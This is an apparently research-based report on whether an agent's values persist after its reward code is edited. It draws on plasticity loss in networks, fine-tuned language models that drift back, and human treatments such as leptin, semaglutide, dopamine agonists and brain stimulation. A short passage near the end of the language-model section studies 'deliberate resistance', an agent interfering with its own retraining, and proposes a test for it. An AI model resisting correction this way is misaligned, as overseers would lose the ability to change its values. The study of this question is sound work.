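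Well-practised actions are the most likely to persist, and Adams's rats kept performing them after they no longer had any reason to. The human experiments provide weaker evidence that longer training alone has this effect, but they suggest that an old habit can reappear when people have little time to decide.

A rat that refuses to eat a pellet may still press the lever that delivers one. This is another reason to test an edited agent away from the place where its reward changed. Some of those tests should require the agent to act quickly.

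## Loss of plasticity in networks that keep learning

After the reward code is edited, an agent can receive the new reward many times and still adjust badly, because its network may have lost some of its plasticity, or ability to learn. A network that has trained for a long time on changing tasks can learn a new task less well than a network with fresh random weights. An edit may therefore come too late for experience to reshape the agent's values well.

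Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, which made DreamerV2 fail when it retrained in only one place. A network that has lost plasticity may still do well on what it learned before and have trouble only with what is new.

*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes measuring plasticity loss by giving the old network and a fresh one the same training on a new task, then subtracting the fresh network's error from the old one's. For example, if the old network ends with an error of 24 per cent and the fresh one with 19 per cent, the plasticity loss is 5 percentage points.

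### Training on one task after another

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in a row. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 pictures. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, although the tasks had not become harder, the networks did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can't learn features of its own.

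In a second experiment, a classifier learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. The old pictures stayed in its training set, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. At first, the classifier was more accurate than networks trained from scratch at each stage, but it fell behind after 40 kinds of object, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use to train language models. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between the robot's feet and the floor. The agent did well until the first change, then got worse and worse as the changes continued.

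They then kept the friction constant. The agent improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing in every episode. The reward hadn't changed either, but a reinforcement learner's training data changes whenever its behaviour does. So an agent could lose plasticity before anyone edits its reward code. It could also lose what it had already learned to do, so lost plasticity doesn't reliably protect good values the way the end of a critical period might.

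A single edit may not cause loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues note that the loss is often severe over many tasks but may not occur over a few. They also consider evidence from reinforcement learning less definitive than evidence from image classification, because an agent that behaves badly collects less useful experience.

An agent can also fail to adjust for reasons other than lost plasticity. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, describes agents in a maze where stepping on lava gave a reward of −1 and ended the episode. When the lava became safe and opened a shortcut, a Dreamer agent never found the shortcut. In the reverse case, where safe lava became harmful, a PPO agent never returned to the maximum score. The first failure looks like the hot-stove effect, while the second could come from lost plasticity,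 poor exploration or both.

Training a fresh network on the agent's stored experiences can help separate these causes. Nikishin and colleagues did this in their study of primacy bias.

### What changes inside the network

Many networks consist of units that output zero unless their input is high enough. Suppose an agent's value for the berry depends on a single unit:

V = v × max(0, wx + b)

Here x is 1 when the agent sees the berry, and the agent learns v, w and b. If v and w are 1 and b is 0, the value is 1, which is correct for a good berry. The programmer then changes the reward to −1, so the first bad berry produces an error of −2. With a learning rate of 0.3, the standard training method lowers each of the three numbers by 0.6. Now v and w are 0.4 and b is −0.6, so wx + b is −0.2. The unit outputs 0, so the value of the berry is 0.

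This is still too high by 1, but the agent can't correct it. Training changes w and b only while the unit is active, and changes v in proportion to the unit's output, so all three updates are now zero. The agent's value for bad berries stays at 0 however many it eats. In a real network, other units could usually make the correction, but every inactive unit leaves the network with less capacity to learn.

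Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the share of inactive units grew steadily while agents learned to play Atari games. Units that became inactive usually stayed inactive. Removing them did not affect the agents' scores, so good performance is weak evidence that an agent can still learn. When Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many inactive units to imitate a better player, the network got worse as training went on, while a fresh network kept improving.

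Sokar and colleagues traced most of the growth in inactive units to the changing estimates that TD learning uses as targets when it corrects each value. To test this, they trained image classifiers and repeatedly shuffled the labels. The number of inactive units jumped at each shuffle but fell over time if the labels stayed fixed. Agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games still developed inactive units, so changes in the agents' experience were probably not the main cause.

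Large weights may also cause a loss of plasticity. In its review of possible causes, *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) explains that some popular training methods limit how far a weight can move in one step. If the limit is 0.001, a weight of 0.1 can change to −0.1 in 200 steps, but a weight of 10 needs 20,000 steps to reach −10. An agent with large weights might therefore take much longer to reverse a preference.

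The units can also become too similar. In Dohare and colleagues' networks, the effective rank of the internal features fell, meaning that a few units could represent most of what the whole layer did. For example, if most of an agent's units respond to how close it is to the berry, it has few other features to learn from when a programmer starts to penalise noise.

None of these changes fully explains the loss. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested weight size, feature rank and inactive units as causes, with largely negative results. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made the loss worse without making any of the three measures worse. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that several independent mechanisms are at work, so fixing one may leave the others. According to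 *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), deep linear networks don't lose plasticity at all. But these networks did have critical periods in the study by Kleinman and colleagues, so plasticity loss and critical periods probably have partly different causes.

Research from October 2026 reports that randomness also affects loss of plasticity. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, report that how much a PPO agent's actions vary at random significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated control tasks. Noise could speed up the loss in harder tasks but help preserve plasticity in easier ones. In the most difficult conditions, unstable TD learning became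 a bigger problem than gradual loss of plasticity.

### Language models

Most of these experiments used small networks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual words. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per language, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

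Larger models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse. The smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters did so only after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training, and P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. The three smallest models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so the decline does not require abrupt changes of task.

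The effects were small, typically a few per cent or less in the larger models, and the formula must be extrapolated well beyond the models the researchers tested. They also compared each model with its own earlier state. A large language model would probably still learn Vietnamese much faster than a fresh network, so it might show no loss by the survey's definition.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that a billion-parameter model first trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 per cent worse on several benchmarks, after being trained to follow instructions, than a version first trained on 2.3 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count this as lost plasticity, but Springer and colleagues think the longer training made the model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so fine-tuning did more damage. Such a model could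 be hard to improve even though its weights are easy to change.

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model fine-tuned on two passes through a set of mathematical examples with one fine-tuned on 32 passes. Before reinforcement learning, the 32-pass model had a slightly higher average score, 10.0 against 9.1. Afterwards, it scored 14.9 and the two-pass model scored 17.0.

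Part of the reason could be that the overtrained model had come to assign very high probability to its usual answers. The reinforcement learning method compares eight answers to the same question and strengthens the better ones. If the model gives a certain kind of answer 5 per cent of the time, about a third of these groups of eight will include at least one. If it gives that kind of answer 0.1 per cent of the time, less than 1 per cent of groups will, so an edit that rewards it would have almost nothing to strengthen. However, going through the same examples 32 times is extreme, and the gap was much smaller in a second experiment with a larger model.

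### What the remedies do to existing values

Researchers mostly judge remedies by how well the agent performs afterwards. A programmer who wants to change one value would also need to know what happens to the agent's other values.

One remedy is L2 regularization, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. It kept Dohare and colleagues' image classifiers improving over at least 5,000 tasks, and it largely preserved the ant's ability to adapt. The survey finds that general methods like this often work better than ones designed specifically to preserve plasticity. But a learned value will fade under this pull unless the agent's experience keeps reinforcing it. If each step shrinks a weight by 0.01 per cent and nothing renews it, 37 per cent is left after 10,000 steps. An agent's caution about a rare danger could fade this way. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning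 via Regenerative Regularization* instead pulls the weights towards their initial settings, which would also weaken whatever the agent no longer practises.

Normalization keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. It isn't designed to erase anything, so it should disturb existing values less, at least if programmers include it from the start. The evidence on whether it preserves plasticity is mixed. It helped Hussing and colleagues' agents, but in one experiment by Dohare and colleagues it improved early learning and made later learning worse. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that resets worked better alone than combined with normalization at every level of observation noise they tried.

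A more selective approach restarts only the units that the network hardly uses. In the berry example, a programmer could set w to 0.5, b to 0 and v to 0. The berry's value stays at 0 at first, but the unit is active again. The next bad berry lowers v by 0.15, and the value begins to move towards −1.

Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation does this throughout training. It gives the least useful units new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero, so the reset units don't disturb what the network has already learned. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. This eliminated the loss of plasticity in the classifier with 100 kinds of object, and a version combined with L2 regularization kept the ant walking well. Sokar and colleagues' similar method, ReDo, resets inactive units at intervals. Across 17 Atari games, it led to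 higher scores than resetting layers or shrinking weights.

These methods probably do the least damage to existing values, but a unit that is rarely active may still matter. Sokar and colleagues score each unit by its average activity relative to its layer, and in most of their tests they restarted units that scored 0.1 or less. Suppose a unit is active only when a person is in danger, which happens in one situation out of 10,000, and that it is then ten times as active as the layer's average. Its score is 0.001, so their method, ReDo, would restart it, and the loss would barely change average game scores.

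Resetting whole layers restores the capacity to learn by erasing what those layers learned, including values the programmer wanted to keep. Nikishin and colleagues' agents could relearn from their stored experiences, but after the programmer edited the reward code, stored experiences would teach an agent its old values again unless the programmer also recalculated their rewards. The agent would also lose any good values it had learned from experiences that were no longer stored.

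Liu and colleagues partially reset overtrained language models by moving every weight halfway back to its value before fine-tuning, then returning the small share of units most responsible for overconfidence fully to their earlier state. This cut the average score from 10.0 to 5.4, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 17.5, slightly above the score of the model with moderate training. The model regained its mathematical skill because it was trained again with rewards for mathematics. If fine-tuning had also taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, the reset might weaken that behaviour too, and rewards for mathematics would not necessarily restore it.

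The most thorough option is training a new agent from scratch with the edited reward code. This removes the old values and avoids the old network's loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues describe retraining as the most common way to add a lot of new data to a network, although it can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. For an agent that has spent years learning in the real world, the programmer would also need records of that experience or years to repeat it. The new agent might also learn different values unrelated to the edit, especially if the result depends on the random seed or the order of experience.

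Programmers of a brain-like AGI might keep its world model and reset only its value function and actor. The agent would then know as much as before and have to learn only what to want. This could undermine Byrnes's hope for the early stage of training, which depends partly on the agent being too incompetent to interfere while its values are still random. An agent that kept its knowledge might become capable again long before its new values had settled.

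Knowing how much plasticity an agent has left would help a developer choose a remedy. To find out, the developer could adapt the Vietnamese test by training a copy of the agent on the edited reward, comparing its progress with that of a fresh agent, and then discarding the copy.

### Fine-tuned models that drift back

A language model can also learn new behaviour easily and lose it as easily. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pre-training, their first and much longer stage of training on text. They call this tendency elasticity.

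In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models and saved copies at three stages. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. The second direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, but some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different answers, so the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

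A second experiment, by Ji and colleagues, is more persuasive. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster after a small number of unsafe examples and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then levelled off. Models trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones followed the same pattern. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pre-training.

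Ji and colleagues attribute this to dataset size. In their theory, a little further training worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training data is 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. The theory treats all the data as one combined training set, but developers train on one set after another. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and that they have not tested elasticity throughout a model's whole training.

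If they are right, a language model could learn new behaviour from an edited reward and then lose it during later training for another purpose. Developers would have to repeat their tests after each round of training. An agent that keeps receiving the edited reward should be less vulnerable, because its experience would keep reinforcing the new values.

Some inertia is intentional. During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, which helps it to keep its existing abilities. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes applying this penalty more selectively, so that the model can still learn. With the usual penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to:

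old probability × e^(reward / β)

β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives an honest answer 10 per cent of the time, and an edit gives honesty a reward of 1 and lying 0. If β is 0.5, the best policy is honest only 45 per cent of the time. If β is 0.2, it is honest 94 per cent of the time. A programmer who edited the reward but left a strong penalty in place would therefore preserve much of the behaviour they wanted to change.

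A model can show this inertia without knowing that it is being trained or objecting to the change, despite what the title of Ji and colleagues' paper suggests. Inertia differs from lost plasticity because a model with inertia can still change quickly if training pushes it back towards its earlier behaviour.

| | Learning something new | Returning to earlier behaviour | Does it depend on the agent knowing about the change? |
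|---|---|---|---|
| Lost plasticity | Slow or incomplete | May also be slow | No |
| Inertia | Possible, but easily undone | Fast | No |
| Deliberate resistance | Slow if the agent can interfere | Depends on what the agent wants | Yes |

A developer could look for deliberate resistance by training two copies of an agent in the same way and telling only one of them about the training. If only the informed copy failed to change, lost plasticity and inertia would be poor explanations, since both copies started with the same weights.

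## Drugs, hormones and surgery that change drives

Doctors sometimes change a person's drives long after the person's values have formed. A hormone injection can reduce hunger or sexual desire, and an electrode in the brain can make something newly enjoyable. These treatments are the nearest thing in humans to editing an agent's reward code, although nobody can rewrite a person's innate reward function that way. Doctors can stop most of these treatments, and the old behaviour may then return.

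The treatments act at different points in Byrnes's model of the brain. Appetite hormones and testosterone act largely on the reward function, in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Dopamine drugs imitate the teaching signal, and electrodes in the nucleus accumbens stimulate part of the critic.

### People born without leptin

Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin. When a person has little fat, leptin falls and the hypothalamus increases appetite. A few people are born unable to make leptin, so they are intensely hungry from early childhood no matter how much they weigh.

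Daily injections can replace the hormone leptin. *Hyperphagia in rare melanocortin-4 receptor pathway diseases* reports that three children ate 45 to 84 per cent less after two months of treatment, and three Turkish adults ate 49 per cent less after two weeks. According to *When Leptin Is Not There*, three treated adults from a Turkish family lost 60, 76 and 48 kilograms in 18 months. The adults' behaviour changed quickly despite a lifetime of overeating.

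Leptin injections change an input to the brain's rule for hunger without changing the rule. The injections that made rats need salt worked the same way. Leptin has no effect in patients whose leptin receptors don't work. It also isn't a general treatment for obesity, because most people with obesity already have plenty of leptin, as *Precision Pharmacotherapy for Childhood Obesity* explains.

Leptin may also restore the effect of a full stomach on people's desire for food. In 2007, Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues scanned the brains of two patients while they looked at pictures of food. Before leptin treatment, activity in the nucleus accumbens rose with how much the patients liked a food, whether or not they had just eaten. After treatment, this happened only when they were hungry, according to *The Use of Functional MRI to Study Appetite Control in the CNS*. The patients may have had the same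 favourite foods as before but wanted them less after a meal.

Some brain changes take longer. *The Effects of Leptin Replacement on Neural Plasticity* describes a 15-year-old Austrian girl whose reward areas responded differently after three days of leptin. Over the following months, her hypothalamus began to respond less to pictures of high-calorie food. The slower change might reflect new learning about food, but she was also losing weight and growing up, which might explain it instead.

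There is little evidence about what happens when people stop taking leptin. One patient in *When Leptin Is Not There* gained weight at times until doctors adjusted the dose. In *Effects of chronic leptin infusion on subsequent body weight and composition*, mice ate more than untreated mice for several days after their leptin supply ended, and their weight rose by about 5 per cent within a week. Their eating then returned to normal. These mice could make their own leptin, so a person who can't make leptin would probably have a larger and more lasting relapse.

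### Appetite drugs and alcohol

Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. In 2021, Domenica Rubino and colleagues randomly assigned 803 people who had taken semaglutide for 20 weeks to continue or switch to a placebo. Over the next 48 weeks, those who continued lost another 7.9 per cent of their weight on average, while those who switched gained 6.9 per cent. In a 2022 study by John Wilding and colleagues, people who stopped taking semaglutide regained about two-thirds of their lost weight within a year.

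A person who has lost fat makes less leptin, which increases hunger. Even if the drug had erased someone's liking for large meals, hunger could lead them to learn it again over the following year, so its return wouldn't show that the old food values were there all along.

Alcohol is a more interesting test because people have to learn to want it. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks to 48 adults who were not trying to drink less. Before treatment and near its end, the researchers offered participants their favourite drink in a laboratory. They paid them to delay drinking for up to 50 minutes, then let them drink as they liked for two hours.

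In the laboratory, people on semaglutide were as likely to drink as people on the placebo and delayed drinking for about as long, but those who drank consumed less alcohol. At home, the semaglutide group drank on as many days as the placebo group but had fewer drinks on those days. They also reported less craving.

This pattern would make sense if the drug reduced the pleasure of drinking while older values still determined when people started. Similarly, the rats that fell ill after sucrose changed the last step of their routine before they changed the first. The fall in craving fits this explanation less well, since craving usually comes before the first drink. Alternatively, people may have stopped earlier because they felt full or sick, since semaglutide slows the emptying of the stomach and can cause nausea. Only 25 participants provided complete data on how much they drank in the laboratory,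 and the effect on average drinks per day over the whole study was not statistically significant.

*Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* counts three published randomised trials of GLP-1 drugs and alcohol by May 2026. The largest treatment trial gave exenatide or a placebo to 127 patients seeking help, but only 58 completed it. Exenatide did no better than the placebo at reducing heavy drinking days overall, though it seemed to help patients with obesity. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* adds that exenatide weakened the response of reward areas to alcohol cues, so weakening the brain's response to a temptation doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. In another of the three trials, people taking dulaglutide drank less than those taking a placebo, but they had joined to quit smoking. Further trials are under way, and *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists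 for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* lists a completed trial of semaglutide tablets with 135 people.

Medical records give some idea of whether an existing addiction weakens the effect. *Associations of semaglutide with incidence and recurrence of alcohol use disorder* covers 83,825 patients with obesity. Patients on semaglutide had a 50 to 56 per cent lower risk of being diagnosed with alcohol use disorder over the following year than those on other weight-loss drugs. The reduction was similar for first diagnoses and recurrences. If old learning made the drug much less effective, the reduction should have been smaller for recurrences. However, patients were not randomly assigned to the drugs, so other differences between them may explain the result.

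Lähteenvuo, Tiihonen and colleagues (2024), in *Repurposing Semaglutide and Liraglutide for Alcohol Use Disorder*, avoided some of those differences by comparing each person's time on a GLP-1 drug with their time off it. People were less likely to go to hospital because of alcohol while taking the drug. This suggests that the benefit may depend on continued treatment, although people already in crisis may also stop taking their medicine.

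### Gambling on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that make dopamine. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. The drugs help patients move, but some patients also begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

In the DOMINION study of 3,090 patients, published in 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found these impulse-control disorders in 17.1 per cent of patients on dopamine agonists and 6.9 per cent of the others. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar difference among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4 per cent against 6.9 per cent. In a Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, the risk rose with the dose.

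The disease itself doesn't seem to be necessary. Beccuti, Guaraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases*, found more impulse control symptoms in people who took dopamine agonists for hormonal disorders. None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, but together they make the drugs a likely cause.

Dopamine agonists may distort how people learn from rewards, without obviously making money or sex more rewarding. A drug that keeps stimulating dopamine receptors could hide part of the dip in dopamine that normally follows a loss, so a gambler would learn less from losses than from wins.

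Suppose a bet wins 8 one time in ten and loses 1 otherwise. The average reward is 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, and someone who learns equally from wins and losses will come to value the bet at about −0.1. If the drug halves the learning rate for negative errors, the value V settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

0.1 × (8 − V) = 0.5 × 0.9 × (V + 1)

This gives a V of about 0.64. The gambler now values a losing bet, although the reward for every win and loss is unchanged, so someone who read only the reward function would find nothing wrong.

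If the patient then stops taking the drug, the value doesn't fall until the patient bets again. With a learning rate of 0.05, the value would take about 39 more bets on average to fall below zero. A patient who stays away from casinos would keep the inflated value without acting on it.

The disorders usually improve when patients stop taking the drugs. In 2008, Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues reported on 15 patients they had followed up an average of 29 months after their first assessment. Twelve had stopped their dopamine agonist or cut the dose substantially. All 12 said they had improved, and ten no longer met the criteria for a disorder. In 2018, Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues found that the disorders disappeared gradually after patients stopped the drugs. *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that most of these behaviours were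 less common among people who had stopped than among current users.

The gambling example predicts gradual recovery. But the drugs may also make tempting things more attractive at the moment of choice, and recovery could then depend on how quickly the brain adjusts to being without the drugs. The person's earlier tendencies matter too. In the Spanish study, patients with these disorders were more likely to have had similar problems before and to have been impulsive before they became ill.

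### Castrated cats with and without experience

The closest test of whether earlier learning blunts a change in a drive involved 15 male cats. Rosenblatt and Aronson (1958), in *The decline of sexual behavior in male cats after castration*, allowed nine to mate between 11 and 81 times each. Of the other six, they separated four from the female at the first mount and allowed two no sexual behaviour. They then castrated all 15, which removed the main source of testosterone, and tested them with receptive females every week.

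All nine experienced cats mated at least once after the operation. Only two of the six inexperienced cats did, both only in the first test, though they went on mounting females for several months. Of the other four, one mounted a female twice and the rest showed no interest. If experience made no difference, the chance that all four cats that never mated were inexperienced would be 1 in 91.

Experience slowed the decline but rarely prevented it. By the third month, only two cats were still mating regularly. The most persistent cats continued for eight months to three and a half years. Others lost interest soon after the operation despite their experience.

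Rosenblatt and Aronson thought the sight of a female could still trigger a practised pattern of behaviour with little hormone to support it. Adams's rats similarly kept pressing a lever after the food had lost its value. But mating also takes skill, and the inexperienced cats may have failed partly because they had never learned what to do. Rosenblatt and Aronson also thought the more persistent cats stopped mating because their erections weakened. Those cats kept mounting females, so they seem to have lost the physical ability to mate before they lost interest.

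How long a behaviour lasts after its hormone is removed depends on the kind of animal as well as its experience. Costantini, Park and colleagues, in *Post-castration retention of reproductive behavior and olfactory preferences in male Siberian hamsters*, note that most male rodents lose the ability to ejaculate within three weeks of castration, but that Siberian hamsters are an exception. Wee (1986), in *Genetic, hormonal, and neuroanatomical correlates of sexual behavior in the house mouse*, describes one kind of mouse that also keeps its sexual behaviour. In experienced boars, mating declined within one or two months of castration, and *Porcine Leydig cells* reports that testosterone fully restored it.

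### How strong a desire is, and what it is for

A treatment could weaken a drive in general or change what the person wants. *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse* (Landgren, Malki and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence on both. This Swedish trial tested degarelix, a drug that stops the body producing testosterone, in 52 men with paedophilic disorder, a recurrent sexual attraction to prepubescent children that causes distress or other harm. The men had all sought help through a telephone helpline. Half received degarelix and half a placebo.

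The researchers combined five measures into a risk score from 0 to 15. After two weeks, the average score had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 with degarelix and from 7.8 to 6.6 with the placebo. This difference was smaller than the 5 points the researchers had set in advance as clinically significant, and most of it came from sexual preoccupation and symptoms of paedophilic disorder. Empathy and self-control did not improve. Nobody has tested whether a lower score means less abuse.

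A later analysis of the same trial, *Effects of testosterone suppression on desire, hypersexuality, and sexual interest in children* (2022), looked at desire more closely.

| | Before | After 2 weeks | After 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testosterone with degarelix (nmol/L) | 16.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Sexual desire score with degarelix | 68 | 44 | 33 |
| Sexual desire score with placebo | 74 | 68 | 67 |
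| Men with degarelix reporting no attraction to children | 0 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 15 of 26 |
| Men with placebo reporting no attraction to children | 0 of 26 | 5 of 26 | 3 of 26 |

Testosterone had almost reached its lowest level by two weeks, but desire kept falling. The men may have been learning that sex was less rewarding than they remembered. Their bodies could also have been adjusting slowly to the loss of testosterone, which would produce the same decline without any learning.

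Of the 15 men on degarelix who reported no attraction to children at ten weeks, eight were still attracted to adults and seven were attracted to nobody. The drug may have changed whom the eight men desired, but a general weakening of desire could have produced the same result if people notice an attraction only above a certain strength.

Suppose a man's drive multiplies his learned attraction to each group, and he notices an attraction only if the product is above 0.3. His learned attraction is 0.8 for adults and 0.5 for children.

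| Strength of drive | Attraction to adults | Attraction to children | What he notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Both |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Adults only |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.15 | Neither |

In this example, the drug does not change what he has learned, and both attractions would return if testosterone did. Overall desire fell more in the 15 men than in the other men on degarelix, which supports this explanation. Richard Krueger, who directs a sexual behaviour clinic in New York, similarly suggested in Psychiatric News' *Fast-Acting Hormone Suppressor May Help Men With Pedophilic Disorder* that the drug may have reduced sexual function in general without specifically affecting paedophilic desire.

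The men also had a reason to say that an unwanted attraction had gone. The trial was meant to be blind, but 22 of the 25 men assessed after degarelix had a reaction at the injection site, compared with one of 26 on the placebo. Many of the men could probably guess which injection they had received, which may have influenced their answers.

The researchers didn't follow the men after the drug wore off, so nobody knows whether the attraction came back. That is the most important missing result for judging whether the drug changed the men's values or only suppressed them.

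Removing a hormone can change what an animal prefers. *Neural and Hormonal Basis of Opposite-Sex Preference by Chemosensory Signals* describes male rats that, for a time after castration, chose between the smells of other rats as females typically do. The result may have little bearing on human attraction, which depends much less on smell.

### A new taste for Johnny Cash

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a continuous train of electrical pulses. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, describe a Dutch patient, Mr. B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens when he was 59. Within six months, after stimulation and therapy, his symptoms had gone from extremely severe to mild.

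Around that time, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He had never cared much about music, though he had preferred the Rolling Stones for decades. Now he bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years. Whenever the stimulator's battery ran down, he ignored Johnny Cash and went back to his old favourites without noticing the change.

His old taste must have survived in some form, because it returned too quickly for him to have learned it again. The loss of the new taste is more surprising. Years of enjoying Johnny Cash should have given the songs a high cached value, yet this had no apparent effect once the stimulation stopped. Perhaps the stimulation changed how his brain read out stored values, or he learned to like the songs only in the state the stimulation produced.

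Mantione and colleagues also wonder whether the patient's new confidence drew him to the music. He called himself "Mr. B. II" and felt like the hero of a film when he listened. This is a single case that nobody planned as an experiment, and his tastes were already changing before anyone thought to study them.

Stimulation of the same area has changed other habits. *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* mentions a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who also gave up smoking and lost weight. In 2019, surgeons in Xi'an reported on eight people with heroin addiction who received stimulation of the accumbens and a neighbouring bundle of fibres. Five stayed off heroin for more than three years, two relapsed after six months, and the researchers lost touch with one. The study had no control group. In 2023, Patrick Bach and colleagues compared real with sham stimulation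 in 12 people with severe alcohol addiction and found no clear difference in how long they stayed abstinent.

### Lesions that ended an addiction

Brain damage sometimes ends an addiction at once. In 2007, Nasir Naqvi and colleagues studied 69 people who smoked when they had a stroke or other brain injury. In 19, the damage included the insula, a part of the cortex involved in sensing the state of the body. Twelve of those 19 quit smoking within a day, found it easy, never started again and had no further urge to smoke. Only four of the 50 people with damage elsewhere did the same.

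These people had not chosen the damage as a treatment, and the comparison group also had a serious illness as a reason to stop smoking. But the study relied on participants' memories of how they had quit. Seven of the people with insula damage did not lose the addiction in this way, so the insula can't be the only place that matters.

The insula is part of the cortex, so the damage may have destroyed some of what the smokers had learned, or cut off the bodily feelings that had triggered their urge to smoke. Either way, the addiction ended without any known change to the rule that had made nicotine rewarding.

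Surgeons in China and Russia have also destroyed small areas of the brain in hundreds of people to treat opioid addiction. Many patients relapsed, and without control groups it is hard to tell how much the operation helped the others. Unlike stimulation, a lesion can't be switched off to see whether the old desire is still there.

### Suppressing a value or replacing it

A change in behaviour during treatment doesn't show that the old values have gone. Mr. B.'s preference for the Rolling Stones seems to have survived for years without influencing what he played. Slow weight regain after people stop taking semaglutide could mean that their old values survived or that they learned them again. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test people soon after the drug had left the body, before they had much new experience with food.

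Edited reward code doesn't wear off, so an agent's old values have longer to fade. But the programmer would still want to know whether they had faded. An agent that behaved well only because a new component suppressed an old desire might return to its former behaviour if that component failed.

The studies of cats and drinkers suggest that established behaviour can partly persist after a drive changes. It does not always do so, since people who had overeaten all their lives began to eat much less within weeks of starting leptin replacement. Hunger affects people at every meal, which gives many opportunities for both an immediate effect and new learning. Rosenblatt and Aronson compared cats that had received the same treatment but differed in how much earlier experience they had. None of the human studies made this comparison.

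The treatments also affect more than the reward function. Leptin receptors are on dopamine neurons as well as in the hypothalamus, and *Hormonal Gut–Brain Signaling for the Treatment of Obesity* describes experiments in which leptin reduced dopamine release in the accumbens. Leptin replacement started puberty in some adults, and *Leptin Replacement Improves Cognitive Development* reports changes in brain structure and function beyond appetite. Testosterone affects muscles, mood and erections. A treated person who stops doing something may find it less rewarding, have less energy for it, or no longer be physically able to do it.

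A general loss of motivation doesn't fully explain these effects. Semaglutide had no significant effect on depression scores in the alcohol trial, and degarelix did not significantly change the men's quality of life. However, two men on degarelix went to hospital with increased suicidal thoughts. Trials this small can also easily miss wider effects on motivation.

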